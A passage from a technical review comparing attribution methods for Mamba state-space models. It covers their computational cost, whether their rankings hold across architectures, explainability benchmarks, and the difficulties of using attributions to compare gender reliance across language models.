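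At these speeds, explaining 1,000 images on VMamba-T takes 56 seconds with MambaLRP and about 2.4 hours with MambaLIFT, which is run with each of four references in turn. Even with one reference, MambaLIFT is almost 40 times slower than MambaLRP. Running MambaLIFT in single instead of double precision might be much faster, but its scores might not add up as exactly. The extra time matters a great deal for monitoring a system in use, though little for studying a few mistakes.

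Most methods in both tables can't be used on closed models, because providers don't release gradients or internal states. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest approximating the gradient. The simplest approximation changes one input value at a time, which takes 150,528 extra runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This is even less practical for text, because words don't change by small amounts and users of closed models usually can't supply their own embeddings. Masking larger parts of the input is more realistic. However, search methods such as EAGLE still need the probability of the answer. If a provider returns only text, users can only compare whole answers, as Javadov and colleagues do.

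### Whether rankings carry over

Two teams ran the same five methods on different state-space models, which allows a rough check of whether rankings carry over. The table ranks the methods by their removal gaps, where 1 is best. The first column covers the two larger Mamba language models, which have 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Integrated Gradients uses the mean-colour reference on VMamba-T.

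| Method | Mamba-1.4B and 2.8B | Vim-S | VMamba-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic LRP | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient×Input | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The order in the first column was the same for both language models on all four text datasets, but it changed with the architecture. The rank correlation with the language models is 0.9 for Vim-S and 0.4 for VMamba-T. Five methods are too few for precise correlations, but MambaLRP stays first and the order of the others depends on the model.

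SmoothGrad's rank changes the most. It came last on the larger language models and second on VMamba-T, although both teams averaged 30 noisy copies with the same noise setting. That setting may suit pixels better than word embeddings. The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad did at least as well as Integrated Gradients on every dataset with the smallest Mamba language model. Changing a method's settings can also shift its rank as much as changing the architecture does. Integrated Gradients rises from fourth to second on VMamba-T when it uses four noise references instead of the mean colour.

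This comparison covers only state-space models, but larger benchmarks cover more than one model family. M4, which Li, Du and colleagues published in 2023, evaluates the faithfulness of attribution methods across metrics, modalities and models. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), the LATEC benchmark paper, evaluates the metrics as well as the methods. This is useful because different metrics can score the same explanations inconsistently, as Kakati and Puhan note. A ranking that holds across architectures under one metric may therefore not hold under another.

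M4 is older than MambaLRP, LaTIM and MambaLIFT, so its rankings can't include them. Rankings of general methods are also a poor guide to how well those methods would work on Mamba. Gradient×Input runs on Mamba without adaptation, but it often ranks words worse than chance on the larger language models.

*XAI-Units* (2025) benchmarks explanation methods with unit tests, which are small checks of one behaviour at a time. Such tests would suit new architectures well, since testing a single mechanism doesn't require a large trained model. One such test could use the recurrence $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t$ with $g_t = \sigma(x_t)$, an old state of 4 and a new token with the value 0. The gate is 0.5, so the new state is 2. Skipping the token would have left the state at 4, so the token matters. But Gradient×Input, MambaLRP and MambaLIFT with a zero reference would all fail this test, whatever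 their removal gaps, because they multiply by the token's value or by its difference from the reference and so give it a score of 0.

### Comparing models through their attributions

People often want to compare models rather than methods, for instance to find out which model relies more on gender. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this with the Medical BIOS biographies by measuring how often gendered words appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens in each explanation. The figures for the three transformers come from an earlier paper, *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023).

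| Model | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| T5 base | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.042 | 0.001 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that both Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the three transformers do. The figures don't support this for the smaller Mamba model, Mamba-130M, compared with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's figures are given to two decimals, as 0.06 and 0.01, and Mamba-130M's round to the same values.

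The gap to GPT-2 is much larger, but it may come partly from the attribution methods. The Mamba figures use MambaLRP, which can't run on GPT-2. The GPT-2 figures are reused from Eberle and colleagues, who used three methods (LRP with rules for transformers, Gradient×Input and the size of the gradient), and the table doesn't show which one produced them. A method that spreads its scores over common words would put more pronouns in the top five even if the model made little use of them.

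How each model splits words into tokens can also affect which words rank in the top five. In one of the published nurse biographies, Mamba's tokeniser splits "NURSE PRACTITIONER" into seven pieces. If those pieces took all five places, "she" would drop off the list even if it strongly influenced the prediction. Eberle and colleagues avoid this by giving each whole word the highest score among its pieces. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say they follow the earlier methodology but describe their measure in terms of tokens, so it is unclear whether they also merged the pieces.

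Using the same method for every model wouldn't be enough to fix the comparison. Gradient×Input runs on all five models, but on these biographies its removal gap for Mamba-1.4B was −0.634, worse than a random order. The comparison would still be between a reasonable map of one model and a misleading map of another.

The comparison between the two Mamba models is more reliable, since the method, tokeniser and data are the same. Even so, the drop from 0.058 to 0.042 could mean either that the larger model relies less on gender or that it uses stronger clues, which push gendered words out of the top five. Mamba-130M's top tokens for nurses included female words but no male ones. This is also hard to interpret, because if most of the nurses in the data are women, there are few male words to highlight.

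A more direct test would swap "she" and "he", along with other gendered words, in the same biographies and count how often each model changes its prediction. This test works on any architecture, even when the model is closed, and doesn't need an attribution method. Attribution could still help by suggesting which words to swap.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues are more cautious in a second comparison, of how far back in a text models use information. They had Mamba-130M, Llama-2 and Llama-3 continue texts of up to about 8,000 tokens and recorded the positions of the most relevant tokens, using MambaLRP for Mamba and LRP with transformer rules for the Llama models. Llama-3 used tokens at middle distances more than Mamba did, but it has 8 billion parameters and was trained differently, so they leave open how much the results depend on model size and data.

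Llama-2's LRP attributions were spread most evenly across the text and reached the most distant tokens, but this was a symptom of the model breaking down, not evidence that it used distant information well. It was trained on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, and beyond that length it produced repetitive nonsense. The tokens that LRP highlighted were mostly line breaks and the start-of-text marker.
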